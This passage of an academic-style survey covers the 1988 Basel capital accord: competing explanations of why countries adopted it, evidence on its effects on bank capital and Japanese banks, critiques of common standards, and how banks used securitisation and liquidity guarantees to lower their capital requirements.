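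Suppose that stricter rules would cost American banks 3 units a year, of which 2 is business lost to Japanese banks. If Japan adopts the same rules, the cost to American banks falls to 1. Japanese banks lose the 2 they would have gained and must also pay to comply. Congress gets safer banks, and American bankers have much less reason to object. American banks gain at the expense of Japanese banks, and the world as a whole need not be better off.

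Oatley and Nabors generalize from the accord, arguing that politicians sometimes propose an international institution to get out of a difficulty at home and intend it to take something from foreigners. They call the accord a case of "redistributive cooperation". Most theories of cooperation begin instead with a gain that all the parties can share.

According to Oatley and Nabors, the United States first used its power in financial markets to remove the option of leaving things as they were, which would explain why Japan signed even if the accord left it worse off. Suppose the old situation is worth 0 to Japan and the accord −2. Japan would reject the accord if it could keep the old situation. But if Britain and the United States are about to apply their own definition of capital to banks in London and New York, and facing this without having shaped it is worth −4, Japan willingly signs because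 −2 is the best result it can still get. A voluntary signature therefore doesn't prove that a country is better off than before.

The most direct evidence of the motive is the 1987 testimony to Congress of Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He said the item he cared about most was capital standards, and specifically "moving Japanese bank capital standards into closer alignment with emerging international standards". This fits Oatley and Nabors's account very well, but it also fits the shared-problem account. If low Japanese requirements kept other countries from tightening theirs, a supervisor who cared only about safety would also have pressed Japan to raise them.

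Western governments were willing to trade access to their markets for Japanese concessions. Britain stopped Japan's regional banks from opening branches until British firms got better treatment on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. France reportedly held up a Japanese bank's application for a Paris branch until Crédit Lyonnais had a seat on the same exchange. In 1988 Congress called on the Federal Reserve to stop recognising foreign firms as primary dealers, which trade government bonds directly with it, if their home countries denied American firms similar opportunities. These disputes were about securities, not bank capital, so they show only that a threat to exclude Japanese banks would have been believable.

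The economist Edward Kane, who collected the British and French examples for the 1989 conference, had a harsher explanation. He treated regulators as an industry whose members compete for firms to regulate. When American and European banks lost business to Japanese ones, their regulators lost business too. He saw the accord as an attempt by regulators to form a cartel. He thought it also let officials leave problems in their own systems, such as deposit insurance that subsidised risk, to their successors.

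Kane agreed that the aim was to restrain Japanese banks, but he expected the accord to fail at this. The rules applied to capital as stated in the accounts, and Japanese banks' market value was far higher than that, so he thought the requirements would hardly raise their costs. He also asked why weak banks and formerly lenient supervisors would not find loopholes. If Kane was right, American officials may have intended a transfer that never took place, so evidence about who gained can't establish what they wanted.

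Grant Reuber, a retired deputy chairman of the Bank of Montreal, disagreed with Kane at the same conference. He thought the accord had made the system safer and had "somewhat" levelled competition. Canada had no part in the British and American deal, so his favourable view counts a little against the idea that only those two countries gained. But he too warned that governments could use the language of safety to advance protectionist aims.

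### Why others copied a rule they had not chosen

Oatley counts more than 100 countries that adopted the standards. Most were not on the Basel Committee, and few had banks that threatened New York's. Neither a bargain among twelve countries nor a transfer from Japan explains why these other countries adopted the standards.

Simmons's explanation in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) starts from the size of the American and British markets. London alone had more than 550 international banks. A financial centre that large can choose its rules for domestic reasons and keep them even if no one follows, because changing its own preferred rule would hurt it more than trying to change everyone else's. Simmons therefore takes the leader's first move as given and asks whether other countries have a reason to copy the new rule or to do the opposite, and whether the leader is hurt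 if they refuse to copy it.

She applies the two questions to four areas of finance.

| | Others have reason to copy | Others have reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal would hurt the leader** | Bank capital: markets reward copying, and an international body spreads information and gives technical help | Money laundering: the leader applies political pressure, through a body that monitors and punishes |
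| **Refusal would do the leader little harm** | Accounts of companies that sell shares to the public: firms adopt the leader's rules with hardly any pressure | Sharing information about securities fraud: the leader makes separate deals with the countries that matter most |

Undercapitalized foreign banks can harm the leader, the United States, because American banks lend to them. Other countries have a reason to copy the leader's rules because outsiders can't easily tell a sound bank from a weak one, so they judge a bank partly by the rules it operates under. Once the main centres have adopted a clear standard, a bank from a country without it looks suspect. Bernard Fraser, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in 1995 that countries outside the Group of Ten had to follow or their banks "risk being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". Simmons doesn't think this would lead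 countries to keep raising their requirements to outdo one another, because beyond some point more capital adds cost without improving a bank's reputation.

Money laundering is a useful comparison because strict rules in one country benefit its lax neighbours. The fewer places that offer secrecy, the more each can charge for it. Bankers in Liechtenstein called even mild reporting duties a direct threat to the country's competitiveness. In 1989 the United States and its allies set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws, publicly names those that fall short and can expel members. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, changed its laws under this pressure. The Basel Committee had no comparable way to punish countries, and Simmons thinks it didn't need one.

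Companies that wanted to list shares in New York needed even less encouragement to follow American accounting rules. Daimler-Benz reported a profit of DM615 million for 1993 under German rules and a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones, but it accepted the American rules in order to list. American regulators gave little support to the international body for accounting standards, since companies were coming to them anyway. Simmons's argument fits the sharing of information about fraud less well. She expected little harmonisation there, but by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than ninety bilateral information-sharing agreements, and she concedes that she probably underestimated how much foreign refusals to cooperate hurt the United States.

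For bank capital, the spread of the rules supports her argument. In a 1994 survey of 129 countries, all had some capital requirement and 92% reported using risk weights like those in the accord. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that, much later, large banks and regulators in poorer countries adopted international standards for a similar reason, to improve their reputation with foreign investors and supervisors.

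Some of Simmons's other examples are less convincing. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand raised their banks' capital after the Asian crisis of 1997, using the accord as their benchmark, at an estimated cost to Indonesia of nearly 15% of GDP. She attributes this to market pressure. But her source for the plans is the three governments' memoranda to the IMF, which was lending to them, and she notes that such plans always covered the Basel standards. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the pressure came from investors and how much from the IMF.

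Simmons also doubts that a race to the bottom can explain the period, because such a race should weaken capital rules, and country after country was tightening them. This is a fair objection to the view that competition always weakens rules, but Dale and Kapstein did not hold that view. They thought that governments were in a race and needed an agreement to stop it. A successful agreement would also lead countries to tighten their rules, as Genschel and Plümper also argue. Simmons allows that a race was conceivable before there was a clear standard to copy, and that small financial centres might still compete by weakening their rules.

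The events of 1986 and 1987 fit Simmons's picture of the dominant country poorly. American regulators shelved their own rules when their banks complained, then waited for other countries to join. A country that could ignore foreign reactions would not have needed to do that. Perhaps New York was dominant only in combination with London. The British and American plan had also excluded unrealised gains on shares altogether, but the talks in Basel let Japanese banks count 45% of them. That concession seems too large to fit Simmons's description of the talks that follow a dominant country's decision as "merely splitting hairs".

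### When a regulator wants common rules

David Singer's *Capital Rules* (2004) tries to explain why a regulator asks other countries to share its rules, a step that Simmons takes as given. He treats the regulator as an agent to whom politicians have delegated a task. In his account, regulators seek harmonisation to relieve political pressure at home, and they are more likely to do so when confidence in the country's financial firms is falling and when foreign firms under lighter rules are gaining market share.

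The combination matters because a regulator facing only one of these pressures has a simpler remedy. If its banks look shaky but face no lightly regulated rivals, it can tighten the rules alone. If they look sound but are losing business abroad, it can loosen the rules or leave them as they are. When it faces both pressures, tightening brings complaints from bankers, and inaction risks a bank failure for which politicians will blame the regulator. Common rules let it tighten without its banks losing business to foreign rivals.

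American bank regulators were in this position after 1982, caught between the debt crisis and Japanese competition. Singer compares them with securities regulators, whose negotiations over capital for securities firms between 1988 and 1992 ended without a common standard. He drew on interviews with thirty current and former regulators and industry executives. The comparison is helpful because the two sets of negotiations covered roughly the same period and subject, but with only two cases, other differences between banks and securities firms could explain the different outcomes.

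Singer's account overlaps with Oatley's, since both begin with American politics. But Singer's regulator only needs foreign rivals to follow the same rules, whether or not they end up poorer. He explains why some regulators wanted an agreement better than he explains why others accepted it. Japan's banks were gaining on those of stricter countries, so by his reasoning Japan's regulators had little reason to seek common rules. Some other explanation is needed for why they signed, such as market power, reputation or a real gain in safety.

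### What each explanation predicts

The four accounts lead to different expectations about the years after 1988. Not all of their proponents stated these expectations, so parts of the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Explanation | Who gains | Who complies | What happens if the leader loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared problem** (Dale, Lichtenstein, Kapstein) | All members, through safer banks and less pressure to undercut | Members that can see the others complying; countries with small banking sectors tend to free-ride | Members still want the agreement, but each is again tempted to undercut, and standards slip unless others take over the lead |
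| **Redistribution** (Oatley and Nabors) | American banks, at the expense of foreign and above all Japanese ones | Countries whose banks need the American market, and no further than they must | Countries that signed under pressure loosen their rules |
| **Copying the leader** (Simmons) | The leader; others do better than if they had stood apart, but perhaps worse than before | Many countries, including non-members, as long as markets reward it | The committee weakens; others keep the standard while it helps their reputation, or copy the leader's looser one |
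| **Pressure on regulators** (Singer) | Regulators that had faced both a loss of confidence and lax foreign rivals | Countries where politicians still fear bank failures | Support fades as confidence returns and revives after the next crisis |

A rise in reported capital ratios after 1988 would fit all four rows, so it would not help us choose between them. The effect on Japanese banks is a better test. If the accord moved income from them to American banks, they should have lost business or market value relative to their rivals when the rules took effect. If it solved a shared problem, capital should have risen relative to the risks that banks ran, and the differences between countries should have narrowed.

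The quality of compliance can also help distinguish the two accounts. A country that copies the accord for its reputation has a strong reason to meet the published 8% capital ratio but a weaker reason to check the loans behind it, because foreign investors see only the ratio. A country that wants safer banks for its own sake should care about both. Loopholes are harder to interpret, because countries that signed under pressure and willing members tempted to cheat would both leave them open.

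The predictions in the last column can be tested when the United States delays or weakens a standard it helped write. The accounts differ on which countries would follow and when. If the shared-problem view is right, the countries whose banks compete most directly with American ones should loosen their rules first, and they should justify it by the business they would otherwise lose. If Oatley and Nabors are right, the first would probably be the countries that resisted the standard from the start. If Singer is right, how long ago the last crisis was should matter more than anything the United States does, so support for strict rules should weaken in several countries at about the same time.

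## Whether the accord stopped a decline in bank capital and evened competition

The supervisors who wrote the accord said they wanted to make banks sounder and competition between them less unequal. The Basel Committee says its members wanted to "halt the erosion of capital standards" that they saw in the early 1980s. If countries had been loosening their rules to help their banks compete, capital should have fallen as banking became more international, and fallen furthest at the banks with the most foreign rivals.

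### Three countries before the accord

Amrein traces capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights, in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. The levels are not strictly comparable, because British and Swiss banks kept some of their reserves hidden.

| | Capital as a share of total assets |
|---|---|
| United States | 8.6% in 1962, 5.3% in 1980 |
| Britain | 2.4% in 1953, about 5% in 1965, 7.4% in 1969 |
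| Switzerland, all banks | 7.6% on average in the 1950s, 6.3% in the 1960s and 1970s, 6.2% in the 1980s |
| Switzerland, big banks | 7.4% on average in the 1950s, 5.8% in the 1960s, 5.7% in the 1970s, 5.9% in the 1980s |

British banks don't fit the theory that competition between countries drove bank capital down. In the late 1950s London became a centre for dollars deposited outside the United States, yet British banks' capital ratio almost doubled between 1957 and 1965. The ratio's low in 1953 had domestic causes. About half of the banks' assets were government securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and the Bank of England put monetary policy first and turned down the banks' requests to raise capital until 1958. Most of the ratio's jump in 1969 came from the banks disclosing reserves they already had.

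In the United States, about 2 of the 3.3 percentage points of decline in the capital ratio came between 1971 and 1974. Bank assets grew by 15% a year in the first half of the decade and capital by 9%. At those rates, a bank's capital would fall from 7% of its assets to about 5.4% in five years, even if no regulator loosened a rule. The fall was concentrated in large banks. Between 1970 and 1980 the ratio dropped by 1.2 points at banks with more than $5 billion of assets, while it rose at small ones. Large banks had the most foreign rivals, so this fits the theory. But they were also growing quickly, and fast growth lowers the ratio with or without foreign competition.

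Switzerland comes closest to competitive deregulation. After the war, its stability, banking secrecy and undervalued franc attracted a flood of foreign money, and the big banks' assets grew faster than their capital. By 1960 they had only 84% of the capital that Swiss law required. The supervisor responded in 1961 by letting them count hidden reserves towards the requirement, up to a limit. It raised the limit in 1967, and the finance minister abolished it in 1972. Amrein estimates that without the looser definitions the big banks would have had to be 15 to 35% smaller.

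The Swiss banks had asked for these changes, and they argued partly by comparing themselves with foreign competitors. Amrein found this argument in all three countries and calls it standard. Banks would have used it in any case, so it is weak evidence of what moved the regulators. He gives more weight to fast growth and crises, and notes that banks and governments often wanted the same thing. His figures leave out Japan, the country the others accused of undercutting them.

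In these three countries the decline had mostly ended before 1988. The Swiss average had been flat for two decades. The largest American banks were exempt from the minimum ratios that regulators set in 1981, but they still issued a good deal of new capital, and twelve of the seventeen already met the minimums when regulators extended them to these banks in 1983. Their ratios overstated some of that recovery, because their off-balance-sheet commitments were growing too. Even so, if the accord stopped a decline in capital, it must have done so in other countries.

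### The rise after 1988

In September 1993 the Basel Committee announced that all banks in the Group of Ten with significant international business were meeting the accord's minimum capital requirement. In 1999 it published *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues), which reviewed more than 130 research papers on the accord's effects and compiled the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets in each member country.

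| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.3% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Lowest country | 6.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Highest country | 11.9% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The middle column shows that by the deadline at the end of 1992 the average had hardly moved, while the lowest country had gained two points. A minimum requirement should have this effect, since it binds only the banks below it. People usually cite the rise in the average from 9.3 to 11.2% as the accord's achievement, but most of it came in the next four years, when the minimum stayed at 8%. Many banks were very profitable in those years, and British and American supervisors were asking individual banks for more than 8%.

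Banks can raise their capital ratio by adding capital or by shrinking their risk-weighted assets. Jackson and colleagues counted 96 cases, each covering one country's banks in one year between 1989 and 1996. Capital grew in 88 of them. In 70 of those 88, risk-weighted assets grew too, so banks mostly added capital without shrinking those assets. In the other 18, risk-weighted assets fell, as they did at American banks from 1989 to 1991.

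### How much of the rise the accord caused

The American recession of the early 1990s makes it hard to isolate the accord's effect on banks in those years. Companies borrow less in a recession, so risk-weighted assets can fall even if no bank is short of capital. Investors may also have been pressing banks to hold more capital for reasons unrelated to the accord.

Most researchers have dealt with this by comparing weak banks with strong ones. They assume that a bank closes part of the gap between its actual ratio and the ratio it wants:

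change in ratio = *α* × (target − last period's ratio) + chance

If *α* is 0.3 and a bank has a ratio of 7% and a target of 10%, its ratio should rise by about 0.9 percentage points in the next period. Researchers cannot observe the target, so they estimate it from the bank's finances and the state of the economy. They then test whether banks near or below the legal minimum raise their ratios faster than the model predicts.

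Undercapitalised banks usually raise their capital ratios faster than well-capitalised ones. Aggarwal and Jacques, whose work Jackson and colleagues reviewed, found that undercapitalised American banks raised their ratios by 2 to 8 points a year more than well-capitalised ones between 1991 and 1993. But in 1991 Congress had passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which required supervisors to take specific action as soon as a bank's capital fell below set levels. The law also emphasised the simple ratio of capital to total assets, which the accord did not use. American banks' average capital ratio rose by 2.1 points in the three years to 1991 and by 3.2 points in the next two years.

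Britain and Switzerland had no such law. Ediz, Michael and Perraudin followed 94 British banks from 1989 to 1995 and found that banks close to their minimum capital ratio raised their ratios by 0.44 points a quarter more than the rest. For 154 Swiss banks over the same years, Rime found a statistically significant but very small effect. The British minimums were confidential ratios that the Bank of England set for each bank, as it had before 1988. According to Amrein, the Bank saw no need to change them when the accord arrived, so the British banks may have been responding to their own supervisor rather than to Basel.

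A comparison within Japan is cleaner because the banks all went through the same boom and crash. Banks with international business had to meet the accord's 8% capital requirement, while purely domestic banks needed only 4% under a Ministry of Finance rule. After 1988, lending growth at the international banks came to depend more on how much capital they had. Lending at the domestic banks showed no such change.

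Jackson and colleagues concluded that no study had proved that capital requirements raise capital, because none could observe the same banks without a requirement. They also doubted that the effects of regulation and market pressure can be fully separated, since investors can punish a weak bank more easily when they have a public benchmark to compare it with. The accord probably helped raise capital ratios at the weakest banks by 1992, along with investors and the American law, and probably explains less of what followed. These conclusions concern reported ratios, which overstated the safety of some banks as they learned to work around the risk weights.

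### Share prices and the Japanese advantage

If the accord took away an advantage that Japanese banks had, their shareholders should have lost money as its terms became known. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, tested this on 57 banks from Canada, Japan, Britain, the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. He compared the banks' share prices with a statistical model's predictions for the days around each of eighteen announcements, from the British and American proposal of January 1987 to the signing in July 1988, and added up the differences.

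Japanese bank shareholders gained about 32%. The total effect for the other six countries was too small to distinguish from chance. Wagster concluded that the accord had left the Japanese banks' cost advantage in place. He thought investors saw it as ratifying the market share these banks had already won and ending growing political hostility towards them in the West, and that these benefits outweighed the cost of raising some capital.

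The later concession on Japanese banks' unrealised gains is not enough to explain the 32% rise. Wagster's total also includes the reaction to the January 1987 proposal, which made no such concession, so investors' disappointment in January and relief in December should roughly cancel out. Investors must either have feared something worse before January 1987 or have expected a benefit beyond the concession.

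His result is open to doubt. In 1991 he had published a smaller study with Cooper and Kolari of twelve announcements and 27 banks in four of the same countries. They found that investors expected American, British and Canadian banks to lose, with American banks losing the most, and detected no clear effect on Japanese banks. The later study deserves more weight because it has more banks and a better statistical method, but a finding that changes this much between two studies is fragile. Jackson and colleagues add that investors' first reaction may be wrong about the long run.

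Even so, both studies fit poorly with Oatley and Nabors's argument that the United States used the accord to shift income from Japanese banks to its own. American banks did worst in the first study, and Japanese banks were the only clear winners in the second. American officials may still have intended a transfer and failed to get it, as Edward Kane predicted. Share prices also don't show whether the accord solved a shared problem, because much of the benefit of safer banks goes to depositors and taxpayers rather than shareholders.

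Countries could also give their own banks an advantage through the choices the accord left to national supervisors. Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996), in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*, looked at how share prices moved when supervisors announced those choices. Individual announcements affected banks' value, but together they did not favour any one country's banks.

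### Why equal requirements left unequal costs

A common percentage evens out competition only if capital costs about the same everywhere. Zimmer and McCauley, whom Jackson and colleagues cite, estimated that in the second half of the 1980s bank shareholders required a return after inflation of 12% in the United States and 3.2% in Japan.

Suppose banks in both countries can borrow at 3% after inflation and get all their capital from shareholders. The table shows what a bank in each country must earn on $100 of loans to pay its lenders and satisfy its shareholders, first at roughly the capital ratios that applied before the accord and then at 8%.

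| | American bank | Japanese bank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: $6 and $2 of capital | $3.54 | $3.00 | $0.54 |
| After: $8 of capital each | $3.72 | $3.02 | $0.70 |

The Japanese bank has to quadruple its capital, but this costs it almost nothing because its shareholders accept such a low return. The American bank adds only $2, but each dollar is expensive, so in this example the accord widens the gap it was meant to close. The true effect would have been smaller, because real banks could meet part of the requirement with cheaper tier 2 capital and American shareholders might accept a lower return from a safer bank. Estimates of the cost of capital also vary widely. Still, the example makes Wagster's finding that the Japanese advantage survived more plausible.

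Tax and accounting rules also differed, as did the chance that a government would rescue a failing bank. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence that the accord had evened out competition, or that it had failed to. Countries' reported capital ratios converged until 1992 and then diverged. The later divergence is weaker evidence of undercutting than it seems, because the lowest national average kept rising. Banks in some countries had moved further above the minimum, and no country's average had fallen back towards it.

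### When Japanese share prices fell

The Japanese advantage rested partly on a stock market boom, which ended soon after the accord was signed. The Nikkei index lost more than half its value between the end of 1989 and the end of 1992. The banks' tier 2 capital fell with the market, by about 24% in the 1991 financial year alone. It rose by about 21% the following year even though share prices had not recovered, so the banks must have replaced some of the lost gains on shares with other items, such as subordinated debt.

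Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and exactly $8 billion of capital, $3 billion of which comes from gains on shares it owns. If those gains halve, its capital falls to $6.5 billion and its ratio to 6.5%. To get back to 8%, it must either raise $1.5 billion, when its own shares are cheap and investors are nervous, or cut its risk-weighted assets to about $81 billion.

Japanese banks did some of both, and they made many of the cuts abroad. They reduced their international lending by 2% in 1991, apparently to improve their capital ratios, then by 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994. By then, Western bankers who had complained about Japanese competition in 1986 had much less reason to complain. The crash and the bad loans it exposed were the main cause of the retreat, but the accord probably hastened it, since a bank with no minimum capital ratio to meet could have shrunk more slowly.

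The same mechanism may have hurt Japan's economy. Small Japanese companies depend on bank loans, and Miyagawa found that they invested less when banks lent less. But Brunner and Kamin estimated that the fall in loan supply reduced output only slightly between 1990 and 1993. Government lenders and insurers made up for some of the lost lending. Part of the fall in lending also had nothing to do with bank capital, because weak companies ask for fewer loans.

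### Adopting the rule and enforcing it

Jackson and colleagues report that about 100 countries had put the accord into their own rules by 1999. A government can do that by publishing a regulation, but enforcing the capital ratio takes a supervisor with the power to make a bank admit its losses and to act on them.

The accord set the required capital ratio but left the harder task, valuing bad loans, largely to each country. A bank with $100 of company loans and $8 of capital reports a ratio of 8%. If $3 of the loans will never be repaid and the bank writes them off, it has $5 of capital against $97 of loans, a ratio of 5.2%. If its supervisor lets it keep the bad loans on its books at full value, it still reports 8%.

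Even rich countries with long experience had struggled to enforce capital rules. When the three biggest Swiss banks fell short around 1960, the supervisor granted them exemptions. The largest fine it could impose was 20,000 francs. In the United States, Bellaire, a small Texas bank, challenged an order to raise its capital to 7% of assets, and an appeals court ruled for the bank in 1983. Only later that year did Congress give regulators clear legal power to set capital requirements.

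Before 1981, American supervisors had no formal minimum and mostly relied on persuasion, so studies of that period give some idea of how a capital standard works when it is weakly enforced. Peltzman found that a bank's shortfall against the supervisor's preferred level had no clear effect on how much capital it added. Mingo found a strong effect, but Dietrich and James repeated his test on later years and could not confirm it. By contrast, capital rose quickly after the 1991 law required supervisors to act. This difference suggests that the 8% minimum really bound banks in fewer than the hundred countries listed as adopting it.

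### The case against a common rule

Some critics think the accord was the wrong instrument even for countries that enforced it. Kobrak and Troege (2015), in *From Basel to bailouts*, argue that its capital rules would not have prevented the bank failures of the 1970s and 1980s that supposedly prompted it. Most European countries had kept their banks safe since the war with other tools. They limited who could open a bank, capped the interest that banks paid on deposits, restricted some kinds of lending and required banks to keep enough cash. Their supervisors also watched banks closely and stepped in when they saw fit. Kobrak and Troege think the accord drew attention away from these tools towards capital and credit risk, and served to placate politicians and bankers.

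Herstatt's failure supports them, because an 8% requirement would have given the bank at most $72 million of capital, about a seventh of what it lost. The accord also required no capital against currency trading until an amendment took effect at the end of 1997. The British banking crisis of 1973–74 supports them too. George Blunden, who ran banking supervision at the Bank of England and was the committee's first chairman, thought those banks had run short of cash rather than capital.

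The debt crisis of 1982 fits less well. In 1981 the eight largest American banks had lent developing countries more than 10% of their total assets, and more than three times their own capital. A bank with capital of 3.3% of its assets would have been insolvent after losing 40% of such loans. The accord would have required the bank in the earlier worked example to hold capital of 4.8% of total assets, just enough to survive that loss. The accord grew out of that crisis and was at least aimed at the right problem. The older tools were also becoming less effective as money moved across borders, since a depositor who disliked a cap on interest rates could send money to London. But the accord let countries keep their rules on cash and lending, and Kobrak and Troege are right that an 8% capital requirement was no substitute for them.

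Viral Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, criticizes equal requirements in particular. Some countries close failing banks and wipe out the owners, while others keep the banks open and let the owners retain part of their stake. Suppose a bank has $8 of capital and a one in ten chance of losing it all in a given year. Its owners expect to lose 80 cents a year in a strict country, but only 40 cents in a lenient country where they would keep half their stake. The owners in the lenient country can therefore lend more cheaply and have less reason to avoid the risk. To make them as careful as owners in the strict country, the lenient country would have to require $16 of capital.

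Acharya's model therefore implies that lenient countries, which rescue banks more readily, should set higher capital requirements than strict ones. If all countries set the same requirement, banks from the lenient country take more risk and win business from the others. The strict country's regulator then comes under pressure to rescue its own banks more readily, so both countries can end up lenient. In effect, an agreement on capital alone shifts the competition between countries to their rescue policies.

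Jackson and colleagues point out an opposing effect. A promise of rescue is worth most to a bank with very little capital, so forcing such a bank up to a common minimum reduces the subsidy it gets from the promise. If the countries with the thinnest capital in 1988 were also the readiest to rescue their banks, a common 8% was an improvement, even though Acharya's reasoning implies their banks needed a higher minimum. The accord allowed any country to set a higher minimum, but a government that is generous to failing banks is unlikely to do so.

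Roberta Romano (2014), in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, worries that a shared standard spreads regulators' mistakes, because they can't be sure which assets will prove dangerous. If one country sets an asset's risk weight too low, its banks crowd into that asset and suffer when it fails. When every country uses the same weight, banks everywhere make the same mistake together, and no healthy banking system is left to lend or to buy what the others must sell. She would let countries depart from the Basel standard, on condition that the other members review each departure and keep checking its effects.

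However, banks had made the same mistake without a common rule. National capital rules differed widely in the 1970s, yet international banks still built up the loans to poorer countries that went bad in 1982. Romano's remedy also brings back the problem the accord was meant to solve, because a country that wants to help its own banks can call a looser rule an experiment. Under her review process, supervisors would have to distinguish real experiments from attempts to help domestic banks, and those supervisors would have banks of their own to protect.

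## How banks met the rules while holding less capital against their risks

A bank can meet a capital requirement by adding capital, by taking less risk, or through regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging its business so that the requirement falls while the risk stays much the same. Arbitrage is usually legal, and the 1988 accord made it easy because its risk weights were broad.

### Selling the safe loans

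The accord required the same $8 of capital for every $100 lent to a company, but banks made their own estimates of how much each loan needed. Suppose a bank thinks it needs $2 of capital for every $100 lent to a strong company and $12 for every $100 lent to a weak one. It starts with $50 million of each kind of loan, then sells the loans to strong companies and lends the proceeds to more weak ones.

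| | Loans to strong companies | Loans to weak companies | Capital the accord required | Capital the bank thinks it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50m | $50m | $8m | $7m |
| After | $0 | $100m | $8m | $12m |

If the bank has exactly $8 million of capital, it reports the same ratio before and after. But by its own estimate, it started with slightly more capital than it needed and ends with a third less than it needs. It also earns more interest, because weak companies pay higher rates. Keeping the safe loans makes little business sense, because the bank would have to charge strong companies enough to cover the cost of holding $8 of capital for every $100 lent, and many of them could borrow more cheaply by selling bonds.

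Banks sold loans mainly through securitisation, in which a separate legal entity buys a pool of loans and pays for it by issuing bonds. According to Jackson and colleagues, the ten largest American banking groups had securitised about $200 billion of non-mortgage loans by March 1998, on average more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. In Europe, new securitisations by banks and other firms grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997. Some of this activity was unrelated to capital rules, because securitisation is also a way to raise money. Jackson and colleagues found the research on whether banks had shifted towards riskier loans inconclusive, since outsiders can hardly measure a bank's risk-taking. But they were sure that the reported capital ratio was becoming less meaningful for some banks.

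### A promise for 364 days

A bank that sells a loan outright gives up the income along with the risk. Before the crisis of 2007–09, many banks kept both and still avoided most of the capital requirement. They used the accord's exemption for promises to lend for a year or less, which the Basle Committee thought generally carried little risk. Banks could write a promise for 364 days and renew it each year.

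Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans, which require $8 million of capital.

1. The bank sets up a vehicle, a separate company with almost no capital of its own that exists only to hold assets.
2. The vehicle buys the loans for $100 million. It raises the money by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that it must repay within about a month, to money market funds and other cautious investors.
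3. The bank gives the vehicle a 364-day credit line. If the vehicle cannot sell new paper to repay the old, the bank will supply the $100 million.
4. The loans leave the bank's balance sheet and the credit line counts for nothing, so the requirement falls from $8 million to zero.

If investors come to doubt the loans, they stop buying the paper. The bank then has to put up $100 million for loans that may be worth only $95 million. If so, it loses $5 million, the same loss it would have taken had it kept them. It may have already used the freed $8 million of capital to support another $100 million of lending.

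Supervisors had tried to prevent this by distinguishing two kinds of guarantee. A credit guarantee covers losses from default, and banks had to hold as much capital against it as against the loans themselves. A liquidity guarantee is meant to cover only a shortage of buyers for the paper, so the bank does not have to pay once the vehicle's assets are in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks got round the distinction. The banks' liquidity guarantees defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Half of the outstanding paper came due within 28 days, so investors could almost always get their money back before the assets counted as in default.

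The capital a bank needed for the same $100 million of company loans depended on the country and the year.

| How the bank held or guaranteed the loans | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On its balance sheet, or in a vehicle with a credit guarantee | $8m |
| Liquidity guarantee, most countries under the 1988 accord | $0 |
| Liquidity guarantee, United States from 2004 | $0.8m |
| Liquidity guarantee, standard method of Basel II | $1.6m |
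| In a vehicle, Spain and Portugal | $8m |

Paper issued by these vehicles doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than all outstanding US Treasury bills. Commercial banks had set up the vehicles that issued about three-quarters of it. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's vehicles had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's tier 1 capital. Those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had issued more than twice its tier 1 capital.

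Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used vehicles to save capital or for other reasons, such as serving customers who wanted cheap finance, by comparing the two kinds of guarantee. Banks with less capital relative to their total assets used liquidity guarantees more, but not credit guarantees, which protected investors in nearly the same way but saved no capital. The timing also points to arbitrage. Growth in the vehicles stalled in 2001, when American accounting officials began to review them after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had used similar ones to hide debt. It resumed in 2004, after bank regulators settled on a capital charge of a tenth of the normal one.

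Spanish and Portuguese banks set up no such vehicles. Their supervisors had closed the gap on their own, as the accord allowed any country to do. It is less clear why other supervisors did not. They may have feared that their banks would lose business to foreign ones, but the American regulators who chose the low charge in 2004 were also answering to banks that would have lost from a higher one.

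On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in American mortgages. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight paper from the vehicles rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate, and by December the amount of paper outstanding had fallen by more than a third. The banks then had to honour their guarantees. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost roughly $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value. A capital requirement of 8% would have covered the smaller loss but not the larger.

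### Why supervisors turned to banks' own models

By then the supervisors had replaced much of the 1988 system. They first accepted banks' own models in January 1996, when they extended the accord to market risk, the risk that the price of something a bank trades will move against it. The committee had proposed a fixed method in 1993. Banks objected that it was cruder than the models they already used, and that it took too little account of how gains on one holding often offset losses on another.

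Under the 1996 rules, a bank could use its model to estimate the loss it would exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. It then needed capital of at least three times that amount. Supervisors could check these models fairly well because prices change daily. If the model was accurate, the bank should lose more than its one-in-a-hundred daily figure on two or three days out of 250 trading days. If it did so on five or more days, the multiplier rose from three to as much as four.

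Basel II let banks use models for credit risk as well. It kept the 8% minimum and added a capital requirement for losses from fraud and failed systems. It also set out what supervisors should review at each bank and what banks should publish. Banks without an approved model used a standard method, which based the risk weight of a company loan on the company's credit rating. The weight was 20% for a company with a top rating and 150% for one with a very poor rating. Loans to unrated companies normally kept a weight of 100%.

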